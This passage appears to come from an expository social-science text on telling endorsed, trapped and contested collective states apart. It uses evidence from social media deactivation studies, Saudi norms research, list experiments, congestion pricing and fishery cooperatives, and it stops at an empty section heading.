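Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those in the main sample. Weighting the two groups by size puts the overall share at about 47%, so Instagram users are split almost evenly on this question.

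The last two rows of the results show that most TikTok users would have chosen a campus-wide break, but only a third would have preferred a world without TikTok. For Instagram, more people wanted a world without it than would have chosen the break. A person can consistently want a month off with their classmates but not permanent abolition, or the reverse. Some of the difference may also arise because the question about a world without the platform involved no money.

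In their policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) favour targeting design features that make non-users feel left out, such as hiding comments from people without an account. They doubt that a broad ban for adults would make sense, because many of the students wanted the apps to exist. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that organizes collective breaks from social media, so they have a financial interest in people believing that such traps are common.

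Researchers can ask the same question about other products much more cheaply in a survey. Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 500 Americans and found that 44% of people who owned a luxury brand would prefer a world without it, and that 91% of iPhone owners would rather Apple released a new model every other year than every year. An employer could ask junior lawyers whether they would accept a pay cut if every associate's hours fell. But survey answers have no consequences for the respondents, so the 91% is weaker evidence than the 60% who chose a joint break from TikTok.

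### A trap or a lack of self-control

Someone who wishes they used an app less may simply find it hard to stop, rather than being in a collective trap. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, let people set limits on their own future screen time. The limits reduced their use substantially, although the people around them had not changed theirs. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

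An observer can separate the two problems by offering a limit on one person's use and then the same limit for everybody:

| | A limit on this person only | The same limit for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Self-control problem only | Accepts | Accepts, but is no keener than before |
| Collective trap only | Refuses unless paid | Accepts |

Only 8% of the students who used TikTok and 14% of those who used Instagram would have quit alone without payment, which suggests that most of them did not mainly need protection from themselves. But the explanations were more mixed when Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who preferred a world without the app why they still used it. For Instagram, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out and 11% mentioned addiction. For TikTok, the figures were 40% and 33%.

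When the researchers asked users to rank three imaginary outcomes, 33% of TikTok users and 29% of Instagram users ranked "only I deactivate" first. Those users could have deactivated that same day without anyone's cooperation. Either they lacked the self-control to do it, or quitting appealed to them less when it was a real option.

The offers can't completely separate the two problems. A joint deactivation also helps the deciding student resist temptation, because going back to the app would end the arrangement for everyone. And people who don't realize they have a self-control problem may demand money for a break they would later be glad they took. Allcott and colleagues found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, so the payment someone demands to quit alone may overstate how much the app benefits them, even when nobody else's behaviour matters.

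A time-limit app is enough for someone with a self-control problem, but a person in a collective trap would get little from one and may be worse off for using it. Experiments in which one person quits can also be misleading when the problem is collective. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) describes a participant who leaves social media while her friends remain heavy users. If her friends rarely meet offline, she may end up isolated. A trial could then find that quitting did her no good, even if she would have benefited had her friends quit too.

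### The week before the TikTok ban

In January 2025, TikTok users in the United States faced a collective change that was about to become real. A law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business or face a ban from 19 January. Between 6 and 9 January, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, surveyed 900 young American TikTok users, who put the chance of the ban taking effect at 46%. (TikTok did shut down, but only for about 14 hours.)

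The researchers asked how much money each user would need to give up another app for four weeks if TikTok stayed, if the user alone had to leave it, and if the ban removed it for everyone. The table gives the share of users who valued the other app more in the first situation named than in the second, minus the share who valued it less, in percentage points:

| Other app | Leaving TikTok alone, compared with keeping it | A ban, compared with keeping it | A ban, compared with leaving alone |
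|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 13.9 | 48.1 | 25.0 |
| YouTube | 24.4 | 41.8 | 16.0 |
| Snapchat | Slightly below 0 | 14.8 | 15.5 |

Snapchat is mainly for messaging friends. A user who quit TikTok on their own had no more reason to use Snapchat than before, but Snapchat became more valuable to them if their friends were losing TikTok too. These answers make it more plausible that students can tell an individual change from a collective one. They don't show whether anyone wanted the ban, because the researchers asked about the value of the other apps.

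The same paper describes a voluntary experiment at the University of Chicago, where more than 800 undergraduates, almost 11% of the total, limited themselves to an hour a day of TikTok and Instagram for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. In earlier studies, individuals who quit moved only 9% to 41% of the time they saved to other apps. The experiment had no control group, so the comparison is rough. But if a group can leave one platform together and meet again on another, answers to a question about "everyone leaving TikTok" may overstate what people would gain, so the observer has to specify what they would have instead.

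Age limits are another kind of collective change. Australia has banned children under 16 from having social media accounts, and by late 2025 nine American states had passed laws regulating minors' use. These laws mostly reflect what adults want for children. It would be better to ask the children, once most of their friends had been off the platforms for a while, whether they would like everyone to be allowed back. If many children evade the ban, though, those who obey it will be in the same position as someone who quit alone. We can't predict their answers from the student experiment, because everyone in it was at least 18.

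### Conditional preferences

A cheaper approach is to ask people what they would do if others behaved differently. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow as long as they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others think they should. An interviewer who uses this definition asks people what they do, what they think others do and what they think others approve of, and then what they would do if those expectations changed. The last question is often about an imaginary person in the same position, so that respondents don't have to admit to anything.

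These questions need only a survey, and they can reveal preferences that people's behaviour doesn't show. In the community imagined earlier, 40% of families follow the majority on cutting. Asking each family what it would do if most others stopped could identify those families.

However, a conditional preference is not a preference between collective outcomes, and the difference can lead to mistakes in both directions:

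| Question | Answer | Do people prefer the other state? |
|---|---|---|
| Would you fish lightly if the other nine did? (the lake) | No | Yes, 10 against 4 |
| Would you fish lightly if the other nine did? (the twin) | No | No, 10 against 13 |
| Would you move if the other nine did? (road beach better by 3) | Yes | Yes, 12 against 9 |
| Would you move if the other nine did? (road beach worse by 3) | Yes | No, 6 against 9 |

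The fishers would fish heavily whatever the others did, so their answers to the question don't reveal the trap on the lake. On the beach, the answers correctly show that each crew follows the rest, but the crews would also follow the rest to a worse beach. An interviewer who has found a conditional preference still has to ask which state people would choose for everyone. All of these answers are hypothetical, and people can misjudge or misreport what they would do.

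### Votes and purchases

Referendums ask people about a change for everyone and then put the answer into effect. They need a public authority to carry out the result, and a national vote is slow and expensive. They also measure how many people want a change but not how much they want it. If the Instagram users had voted on the joint deactivation, it would have failed with 46% support. Yet the average payment users required to accept it was slightly negative, because those who wanted the break would have paid more in total than the others required.

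People's votes and purchases can also suggest conflicting preferences. In 2008, about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 2, which required farmers to give egg-laying hens enough room to turn around and spread their wings. Most of the eggs sold in the state at the time came from hens in cages too small for that. An observer might infer from the purchases that Californians preferred cheap eggs, but from the votes that they preferred better treatment for hens.

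The isolation paradox can explain why people buy cheap eggs but vote for a law requiring better ones. Suppose better eggs cost a household $30 more a year. Buying them alone improves the lives of two or three hens, which the household values at $5. The law improves the lives of millions of hens, which the household values at $200. The household therefore buys the cheaper eggs and votes for the law, and both choices reflect the same preferences.

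But a household that cared much less might vote the same way. Suppose another household values the law at only $20, so it would be $10 worse off if the law passed. If its vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the result, voting yes costs it a thousandth of a cent on average. Even a faint sense of having done the right thing would outweigh that. The student experiment had a milder form of the same weakness, since each student knew that someone else would probably decide for the campus.

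Votes and purchases may also differ for less interesting reasons. Shoppers may not know how farmers kept the hens, and voters may not expect the law to raise prices. Voters and the people who buy most of the eggs may also be different people, and a voter who eats no eggs gives up nothing by supporting the law. Researchers could test some of these explanations by stating the expected price rise in the question and comparing the same people's votes and purchases.

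Researchers can also check whether people still support a change after paying for it. California egg prices rose after Proposition 2 took effect in 2015. In 2018, the state's voters approved a stricter rule, Proposition 12, again with about 63% of the vote. Some voters may still not have connected the law with the price of their eggs, but the second vote is harder than the first to dismiss as a choice made without knowing the cost.

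## When what people say about the status quo misleads

Suppose an interviewer asks the ten crews whether the lake should stay as it is, and eight say yes. Their answers may depend on what they think the other crews want, who might hear them, how long they have lived with a depleted lake, and what they expect a new rule to do. Any of these can make people seem to endorse a trap. Some can also make people complain about a state they would miss if it changed.

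### Misjudging what other people want

People know their own view of a custom but have to guess at everyone else's. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others don't. Each person then acts on that mistaken belief, which helps sustain it in everyone else.

Suppose a husband would gain 2 if his wife took a job outside the home, but would lose 5 times the share of his neighbours he thinks would disapprove. If he knows 13% disapprove, he expects to lose 0.65 and is happy for her to take the job, but if he thinks half do, he expects to lose 2.5 and objects. His mistaken belief would also lead him to mislead an interviewer who asked what people in the neighbourhood want.

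In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) looked for this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives work. They brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, a man knew half the others in his group. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters of the men underestimated how many in their group had agreed.

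The researchers then showed half the men their group's true answers. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service for women. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either at home or outside it for 20% more pay. Before making the offer, the company told some of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

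| Outcome | Not told the true level of support | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Men who signed their wives up | 23% | 32% |
| Wives who had applied for a job outside the home 3–5 months later | 6% | 16% |
| Wives who had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
| Women who chose the job outside the home | 18% | 33% |
| Women who turned up to do it | 15% | 26% |

The men learned only what other men thought, and nothing new about their wives or the job service. The sign-up rate rose among men who had underestimated their group's support and didn't change among the rest. This is good evidence that a mistaken belief was holding some families back. Other things mattered too, since two thirds of the men who heard the true figure still took the gift card. A man can think that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to, and his wife may not want the job either. The study was too small to show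 whether more wives ended up employed.

Misperception can also depend on the wording of the question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* put the same two statements about women's work to male and female students in Riyadh and largely reproduced the underestimation, but found a markedly different pattern for questions about how women's work affects the family. An observer who finds a misperception about one statement therefore can't assume it extends to the whole custom.

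Similar mistakes occur on a much larger scale. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes. When the interviewers asked how many of their compatriots would, the average guess was 43%, and it was too low in every country. (Plous's surveys suggested that the two nuclear superpowers may have misread each other in much the same way.)

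Some of this gap may not be a mistake. Saying yes to an interviewer is free, so a respondent who guessed 43% may have reasonably estimated how many people would actually pay. The Saudi study checked for a similar problem by asking men to guess both what other men truly thought and how they had answered, and the two guesses were almost the same.

It is also hard to say how much correcting the belief would increase willingness to contribute. For each extra percentage point of support they expected from others, people were 0.46 points more likely to be willing to contribute themselves. If the belief caused the willingness, closing the 26-point gap would raise willingness by about 12 points. But people who are willing may assume that others are like them. An experiment that changes the belief avoids this problem. *Cognitive Abilities and the Demand for Bad Policy* (Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini,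 2025) cites one by Andre and colleagues, in which people who learned the true level of support gave more to environmental causes.

An interviewer can detect this error by asking each person for their own view and a guess at everyone else's, then comparing the guesses with the views people reported. In the Saudi case, men who rarely discussed women's work with friends and relatives misjudged others' views by much more than men who discussed it often. Customs that people don't talk about are therefore a good place to look for this error.

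### Hiding a view under pressure

This check assumes that people report their own views honestly. The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. It differs from pluralistic ignorance, in which people may answer an anonymous question truthfully and be wrong only about what others think. The two reinforce each other, because people who hide their discontent make it look rare, which gives others a reason to hide theirs.

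Kuran used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part. A version of his model works on the lake. Suppose a powerful boat owner punishes anyone who criticizes heavy fishing, and each of the ten fishers will speak out only once a certain number of others have:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10.

The fisher whose number is 0 speaks out alone, and nobody follows, because the next two are each waiting for two others. Suppose one of those two becomes slightly braver and needs only one other. That fisher speaks, which is enough to bring in the next, and so on until nine of the ten are criticizing heavy fishing. An observer would see public opposition jump from one fisher to nine and might conclude that most of them had changed their minds, when the only change was that one fisher had become slightly more willing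 to speak.

A list experiment lets people admit to a view without the interviewer learning who holds it. The researcher randomly splits respondents into two groups. One group sees, say, four statements on various subjects, and each person reports only how many they agree with. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.9, about 80% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

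Bursztyn and colleagues used this method in their national survey of about 1,500 Saudi men. When asked directly, 82% supported women working outside the home, and the estimate from the list was 80%, so fear or politeness doesn't seem to have affected the direct answers much. The gap can be much larger when people fear the government. In a 2024 study, Carter, Carter and Schick found that over 90% of Chinese respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the estimates from list experiments were only between 50% and 70%.

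List experiments are imprecise because the answers to the other statements add noise. If people's totals have a standard deviation of 1, an estimate from two groups of 375 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 points for asking all 750 people directly. List experiments can also exaggerate how much people are hiding. Suppose 92% really agree, but a quarter of respondents don't read carefully and answer "two" whichever list they see. Those people add nothing to the difference between the groups, so the estimate falls to 69%. Researchers can check for this by adding a statement that nobody has a reason to lie about and seeing whether the list underestimates agreement with that too.

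A private ballot doesn't need such arithmetic, and its result can take effect. In Poland's partly free election of June 1989, the opposition movement Solidarity won 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate and every seat it was allowed to contest in the lower house. But voters have to believe that the ballot is secret. In a village with ten boats, a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted, and after a vote of nine to one, people may try to find out who dissented.

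Social pressure doesn't always favour the status quo. A crew may tell visiting conservationists that it would welcome a closure, or parents may deny supporting a custom that the law forbids. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that they couldn't predict which way respondents would skew their answers, since a man might fear the researcher's disapproval or his neighbours'. An observer needs to know whose disapproval a person fears before correcting their answer.

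### Approving of what exists

People can also sincerely approve of a situation because they can't leave it. The philosopher Jon Elster calls this adaptive preference formation in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People adjust what they want to what they can get without noticing, because wanting the unattainable is unpleasant. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately learning to make the best of things and from changing one's mind after trying something new.

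In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one in forty widows did. Amartya Sen, who drew attention to these figures, argued that the widows had little reason to be so content and had learned to expect less. This may be adaptation, but the figures would also fit if the widows were healthier or reluctant to complain, so the argument relies on other evidence about how widows lived.

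People's approval of the status quo can rise even when they aren't suppressing a wish for something else. The psychologist Scott Eidelman and colleagues (2009) describe an existence bias, a tendency to treat something's existence as a sign that it is good. In their experiments, students judged a university requirement more favourably when they thought it was already in force than when they thought it was an alternative. In a follow-up the next year, people thought better of acupuncture the older the researchers said it was.

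A practice's age can be a fair sign of merit when anyone can abandon the practice alone. If fishers have tied a certain knot for 200 years, it probably holds, because each of them could have switched to a better one. The muddy beach's age is not a sign of merit, because no boat could gain by leaving alone. If an observer used people's fondness for an old beach to confirm what the algorithm from the vase tests inferred, they would be counting the same mistake twice.

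Researchers can test for the existence bias by describing the same arrangement as established to some people and as a proposal to others. They can also ask about changes in both directions, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord call the reversal test. Suppose a lake's rules allow four heavy boats, and a fisher objects to allowing two and also to allowing six. Four may be the best number, but it would be a coincidence if the present number were always best. The fisher may also have a good reason to avoid any change, such as the cost of new gear, much as Swedes in 1955 may have voted against driving on the right to avoid the trouble of switching.

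Adaptation is harder to detect because it changes what people want, not just how they answer. Elster suggests checking whether the preference reverses when the available options do. If crews who move to the road beach come to like it, and still prefer it after returning to the mud, they have learned something, and their earlier approval of the mud reflected inexperience. If they prefer whichever beach they are on, they are adapting, and neither answer is good evidence of which beach is better for them.

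Many philosophers are uneasy about discounting people's approval in this way, since it can imply that people don't know their own minds. Uma Narayan raises the problem in discussing women of a Sufi community in Old Delhi who lived in seclusion and veiled in public. Many told her that the veil was hot and restrictive, but also that it mattered to their standing and their sense of propriety. They knew the drawbacks and were choosing sensibly among limited options. An outsider who treated their approval as a mere product of their circumstances would miss both their reasons and their complaints.

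Everyone adapts to their circumstances, including a wealthy lawyer who says that long hours are worth it. But observers are more likely to suspect adaptation in people who are poor or whose customs they dislike. If an observer considers adaptation only when people approve of something it dislikes, it is applying its own preferences.

This objection is a strong reason not to overrule people, but a weaker reason not to ask them again. Letting the crews on the mud try the other beach for a month, and believing what they say afterwards, doesn't disrespect them. Where a trial is impossible, people's approval is less informative because they have had no alternative, but it still isn't evidence that they want to leave. Narayan's example also suggests asking people about particular costs and benefits, not only whether they approve overall.

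### Misjudging how others would respond to a new rule

People may report their wishes honestly and still vote against a rule that would give them what they want, because they misjudge what everyone else would do under it. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018), in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects*, tested this with a Prisoner's Dilemma and a tax that takes 1 from anyone who cooperates and 4 from anyone who defects:

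| A player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no tax | 9 | 3 |
| Defect, no tax | 11 | 5 |
| Cooperate, with the tax | 8 | 2 |
| Defect, with the tax | 7 | 1 |

The tax lowers every payoff in the table, but it raises what the players earn from 5 each to 8 each, because their best choice changes from defecting to cooperating. A voter who expects the partner to keep defecting sees only the direct cost, a loss of 3 even if the voter switches to cooperating. Most participants who had played the untaxed game voted to keep playing without the tax.

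Participants also made the opposite mistake. Those who started with the tax tended to support abolishing it, because they looked forward to the higher payoffs and underestimated how many others would start to defect. On the lake, a fisher might complain about a rule that keeps all ten boats fishing lightly, expecting to get 13 instead of 10 if he were free of it and the other nine still held back. But if the rule were abolished, everyone would get 4. An observer who took the fisher's complaint at face value would mistake an endorsed state for a trap.

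Opposing the tax isn't always a mistake, however. From the payoffs, a player who makes the best choice under either set of rules gains from the tax only if it raises the chance that the partner cooperates by more than 50 percentage points. Nunnari and colleagues had 701 British participants choose between the two games after learning how their partner had scored on a test of abstract reasoning. The partners had already made their choices, so the researchers could calculate which game really paid more:

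| Partner's score | Best payoff without the tax | Best payoff with the tax | Rise in cooperation that these payoffs imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (3 of 18) | 8.39 | 7.22 | From 57% to 87% |
| High (15 of 18) | 6.58 | 8.00 | From 26% to 100% |

Participants who scored well were more likely to choose the tax, but only when their partner had also scored well. A player with a low-scoring partner was right to reject the tax, although both would have done better under it if both had understood it. A fisher who opposes a closure because other crews would ignore it may be equally right. This may explain why many fishermen around Uvira wanted better enforcement but not a closed season.

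An observer therefore has to ask what people expect as well as what they want. One way is to change the reform so that pessimists have less to fear. *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,104 participants that added a prize for anyone who cooperates while their partner defects and a penalty for anyone who defects while their partner cooperates. If both cooperate, neither the prize nor the penalty applies.

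Suppose the prize and the penalty are both 4 and there is no tax. A player who cooperates alone then gets 7 instead of 3, which is more than the 5 that both players get now, so even someone who expects the partner to keep defecting has a reason to vote for the reform. In the experiment, 72.5% voted to keep the Prisoner's Dilemma when the alternative was a tax, 58.3% when it was a tax with prizes and penalties, and 30% when it was prizes and penalties alone.

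The last figure is partly due to mutual cooperation also paying more without a tax. The fall from 72.5% to 58.3% is better evidence because the tax was the same in both cases. Participants who had voted to keep the Prisoner's Dilemma also tended to overestimate how much people would cooperate in it. None of these votes shows that most people liked the result of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which paid everyone less than any of the reforms would have.

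*Equilibrium Neglect and Political Feasibility* applies a similar idea to congestion pricing, which charges drivers for using busy roads. In a survey of six American metropolitan areas, people underestimated how much a charge would reduce traffic, and the pessimists tended to oppose it strongly. Support rose significantly when the proposal included compensation that the government would pay only if traffic stayed heavy. An observer can use such a guarantee to test why people oppose a charge, because it should win over those who doubt the charge will work but not those who would dislike it even if it worked. The joint offer used with the TikTok students avoids the problem differently, by specifying what everyone else will do.

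### Trying the change first

A trial lets people see how others respond before they decide. Stockholm tried a congestion charge in 2006. According to *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014), two thirds of the public opposed it beforehand, and the small Green party forced the trial through in exchange for supporting the national government, although the city's mayor had promised not to introduce charges. Traffic jams shrank greatly, opinion shifted quickly, and a narrow majority voted to keep the charge.

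The shift may have happened because residents learned that the charge worked, which would mean their earlier opposition came from a bad forecast. Or they may have come to like the charge because it existed. The timing of the vote slightly favours learning, because the trial had ended several weeks earlier and voters were deciding whether to bring the charge back. But support kept growing for years after the charge became permanent in 2007, and both explanations could have contributed to that growth.

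*Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* finds that support rose at first in Gothenburg, which introduced a charge in 2013, as it had in Stockholm, and then slipped a little in both cities after officials revised the systems. To test whether support rises because people learn what a charge does, a researcher could ask the same people before and after a trial how much they think it affects traffic. If support rises just as much among those who predicted the effect correctly, learning can't be the main reason.

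Experiencing a policy doesn't persuade everyone to support it either. NY1 (2025) reported that 51% of voters in New York State opposed Manhattan's toll in December 2024, just before it began, and 29% supported it. By March, 40% wanted to scrap it and 33% wanted to keep it. Siena College (2025) found that the gap narrowed to 41% to 39% in May, but widened to 44% to 37% in a poll released on 1 July. The pollsters changed the question after the toll began, so some of the early shift may come from the wording.

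The state-wide figures also hide a conflict. In March, voters in New York City favoured keeping the toll by 42% to 35%, while those in the nearby suburbs favoured scrapping it by 48% to 30%. The poll didn't cover drivers from New Jersey. Better forecasts can't resolve this conflict, because some people enjoy the quieter streets while others pay to drive on them.

### Opposite errors behind the same answer

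An observer who knows about these errors might decide to discount all approval of the status quo, but that would often make matters worse. Each error can make a trap look endorsed, and most can also do the reverse:

| Error | A trap looks endorsed when | An endorsed or unavoidable state looks like a trap when |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging others' wishes | People think they are alone in wanting change | A loud minority convinces people that everyone is unhappy |
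| Hiding a view | Critics fear punishment | Supporters fear looking backward or selfish |
| Approving of what exists | People stop wanting what they can't have | Rarely |
| Misjudging others' responses | People expect a good rule to change nobody's behaviour | People expect others to hold back without the rule, or to obey a rule that they would ignore |

People who put too much faith in a new rule can mistake the status quo for a trap when there is no better state to move to. Suppose a closure would cost each of the ten crews 2 for patrols. If all ten complied, they would earn 8 each instead of 4, so a crew that expects full compliance will say they are trapped. If only three complied, they would earn 3 each and the other seven would earn 7 each, before paying for the patrols. After paying, the ten crews would average 3.8, slightly less than the 4 they earn without the closure.

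The same poll result can therefore be wrong in opposite directions. Suppose 60% of people in each of two towns say they want to keep a rule. In the first town, only 40% really do, and another 20% oppose the rule but are afraid to admit it. In the second, 80% would want to keep it if they understood its effects, but 20% wrongly think that everyone would behave just as well without it. A secret ballot would lower support to 40% in the first town and leave it at 60% in the second. Showing people what happened in a similar place that dropped the rule might raise support to 80% in the second town, but it wouldn't make the first town's critics less afraid.

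## Judging whether a state is endorsed, trapped or contested

An observer who has watched ten heavy boats and interviewed their crews still needs an order in which to use the evidence. It makes little sense to survey people about a limit that nobody could enforce, or to average their answers before finding out who would lose. These questions are best taken in turn:

1. Whom does the present state affect, and what exactly is the alternative?
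2. Could people reach the alternative, and would it last?
3. Who would lose from the change?
4. What keeps the present state in place?
5. What would people choose if they decided together?
6. How probable is each verdict, given the answers?

### Naming an alternative that could last

Nobody can say whether heavy fishing is unwanted without saying what would replace it. Suppose the proposal for the lake is to hold all ten boats to light fishing, with the same patrols as before, which would leave each crew with 8 a season instead of 4. (All the lake's numbers are invented.)

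Whether it would last depends on how many breaches the patrols catch. A crew that cheated would still gain 3, but each crew would now lose only 4 a season after a collapse. If the crews give next season 0.8 of the weight of this one, the patrols have to catch at least 19% of breaches to meet Dasdan's condition for a lasting threat.

Dasdan also proves that when the condition fails, no other arrangement based on what everyone can observe would keep all ten boats fishing lightly every season. The proof assumes no false alarms and no outside penalties, and it does not rule out partial or temporary restraint. Fines could therefore still make the limit hold. If patrols catch one breach in ten, a fine of more than 30 would outweigh the expected gain of 3 from cheating. An observer who finds that one alternative would collapse should look for one that would last before concluding that heavy fishing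 is the best the crews can do.

An alternative can also turn out worse than it looks. Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive. When news raises the value of a share, the fastest trader can buy at the old price before the seller withdraws the offer, so trading firms spend heavily to be millionths of a second faster than each other. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) estimates that about $5 billion a year is at stake in global equity markets. One proposed fix is to collect orders for a short interval and execute them together at a single price, which would make tiny differences in speed worthless.

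Taiwan's exchange used to trade in batches like this and switched to continuous trading in 2020. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews evidence that shares in small and medium-sized companies then became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, although individual investors in smaller companies lost more. This shows that a wasteful race can still be better than one way of ending it. It doesn't show that shorter batches would fail, because Taiwan's lasted several seconds, much longer than needed to end a race over millionths of a second.

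### The salmon race at Chignik

In a trapped commons, nearly everyone loses from the race, while in a contested one most people lose but some are good at racing and benefit. An observer sees the same crowded water in both cases and hears many of the same complaints. Studies that report only the total gain from reform don't show which case applies.

The salmon fishery at Chignik, in south-western Alaska, is a clear example. The state issued 100 permits and capped the total catch, but each crew kept whatever it could catch before the season closed. The salmon swim in from the open ocean, through a lagoon near the port and into a single river. They are cheapest to catch near the port, but a crew that waits there risks losing them to boats that have gone further out.

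In 2002 the state's fisheries board let permit holders form a voluntary cooperative each year and gave it a share of the catch. Those who stayed out fished at different times from the co-op and raced each other for the rest. The co-op had 77 members in its first two years and 87 in 2004. It used fewer boats, fished closer to port and shared information about where the fish were. Deacon, Parker and Costello estimate in *The Efficiency Gains from Coordinating Use of a Shared Resource* that the co-op raised the net value of the fishery by at least 33%.

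The co-op then collapsed and the old race resumed, because two permit holders who had stayed out of the co-op sued. The courts overturned the regulation, ruling that Alaskan law required permit holders to operate their own boats. The Alaska Supreme Court describes the man who brought the case as a "high-earning" fisher, and someone who catches more than average in a race has good reason to defend it. An observer who didn't know about the lawsuit would probably diagnose a trap that the crews had briefly escaped.

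The rule for dividing the catch also gave outsiders a reason to object. With fewer than 85 members, the co-op received nine-tenths of an equal share for each member, and with 85 or more it received a full share. When the co-op had 77 members, the 23 independents were left with an average of 1.33% of the catch each. When it had 87, the remaining 13 averaged 1% each, a quarter less, because other people had joined the co-op.

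Deacon and colleagues conclude that dividing the catch so that nobody lost was feasible. The race was therefore contested relative to the co-op that Alaska set up, but it might have been a trapped equilibrium relative to a co-op that left the independents more fish. They also point out that people sometimes resist a change that would benefit them, to bargain for a larger share of the gains. A lawsuit is therefore good evidence that somebody objects to a change, but weaker evidence that the change would make them worse off.

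The lake can be contested in the same way. Suppose two of the ten crews fish in deep water, where the other boats don't affect their catch. They still gain 3 from heavy fishing, so they fish heavily like the rest. Leaving aside the cost of patrols, a limit on all ten boats would raise the other eight crews from 4 to 10 each and lower these two from 13 to 10. A limit that exempted the two deep-water boats would raise the other eight crews from 4 to 8 each and leave these two at 13, so nobody would lose.

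Sometimes no equilibrium suits everyone. Volpe gives the example of two groups deciding whether to be vaccinated, each of which would rather not do what the other does. If these preferences are strong enough, one equilibrium has most of the first group vaccinated and another has most of the second. Each group prefers the one in which its own members are vaccinated. An observer who interviewed only one group could easily mistake the other group's preferred outcome for a trap.

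### What keeps the present state in place

Somebody can profit from a state without their profit being what sustains it. Ten crews may instead be stuck because they distrust each other or because meetings take too much time or money. The observer has to find out who could change the state and what they would lose by doing so.

In stock trading, exchanges help trading firms keep the race for speed going. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) estimates that American exchanges earned $1.3–1.5 billion in 2022 by selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. They earn far less from trading itself, where their fees average about a hundredth of a cent per share.

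In the model built by Budish and colleagues, an exchange that ended the speed race on its own platform would at first win business from its rivals. The rivals would then copy it, and all the exchanges would lose their income from selling speed. That threat can keep the exchanges from ending the race, just as a similar threat could keep crews fishing lightly. Investors pay for the race through worse prices, but the exchanges are cooperating successfully, which an observer who studied only the trading firms would miss.

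One way to test whether people are blocking a change because of their own interests is to pay them to cooperate. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) studied football makers in Pakistan who had received a better production technology. The researchers offered one cutter and one printer in each firm about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they could use it. The payment was small for the firm, but it significantly increased adoption. If it had made no difference, the obstacle would more likely have been something else, such as a technology that didn't work well.

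### Three standards for calling a state unwanted

Once the observer knows who would gain and who would lose, it still needs a standard for saying that people don't want the present state. Here is how three common ones judge some invented changes among ten people:

| Change | Everyone agrees | A majority agrees | Gains could compensate the losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight gain 6 each, two lose 3 each | No | Yes | Yes, 48 against 6 |
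| Six gain 1 each, four lose 3 each | No | Yes | No, 6 against 12 |
| Three gain 10 each, seven lose 1 each | No | No | Yes, 30 against 7 |

Unanimity protects the two deep-water crews, but it also gives a veto to anyone holding out for a better deal. Under majority rule, the second change passes even though its losses are twice its gains. The compensation standard takes the amounts into account, but it doesn't require anyone to pay the losers. If the winners pay, the first change becomes a Pareto improvement. Each of the eight crews could give up 1 and still be 5 better off, and the two deep-water crews would each receive 4 for a loss of 3.

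Measuring gains and losses in money also gives more weight to people who have more of it. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) proposes a measure that avoids this. It rescales each person's payoffs so that the gap between their best and worst Pareto optimal outcomes is 1. A state's inefficiency is how far its average rescaled payoff falls below the highest average that any outcome achieves.

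On the original lake, a fisher's best Pareto optimal outcome is 13, from being the only one to fish heavily. The worst is 7, from fishing lightly while three others fish heavily. Outcomes with four or more heavy boats aren't Pareto optimal, because everyone would do at least as well if all ten fished lightly. One unit is the difference between the best and worst, which is 6. Each fisher gets 6 less when all ten fish heavily than when all ten fish lightly, so the inefficiency of all ten fishing heavily is 1.

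The rescaling makes it possible to compare a lake with, say, a badly run school lottery. But it gives everyone's stake the same importance, so a fisher whose livelihood depends on the lake counts no more than one who fishes for fun. The observer also has to know people's preferences before it can calculate the measure, so the measure can't help diagnose a trap.

A state is trapped if nearly everybody would leave it, which is close to the unanimity standard. It is contested if a change has only majority support, or if the winners could compensate the losers but won't. There may still be a strong case for changing a contested state, but an observer who called it a trap would be presenting a judgement about whose interests should win as a finding about what people want.

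### From ten answers to a probability

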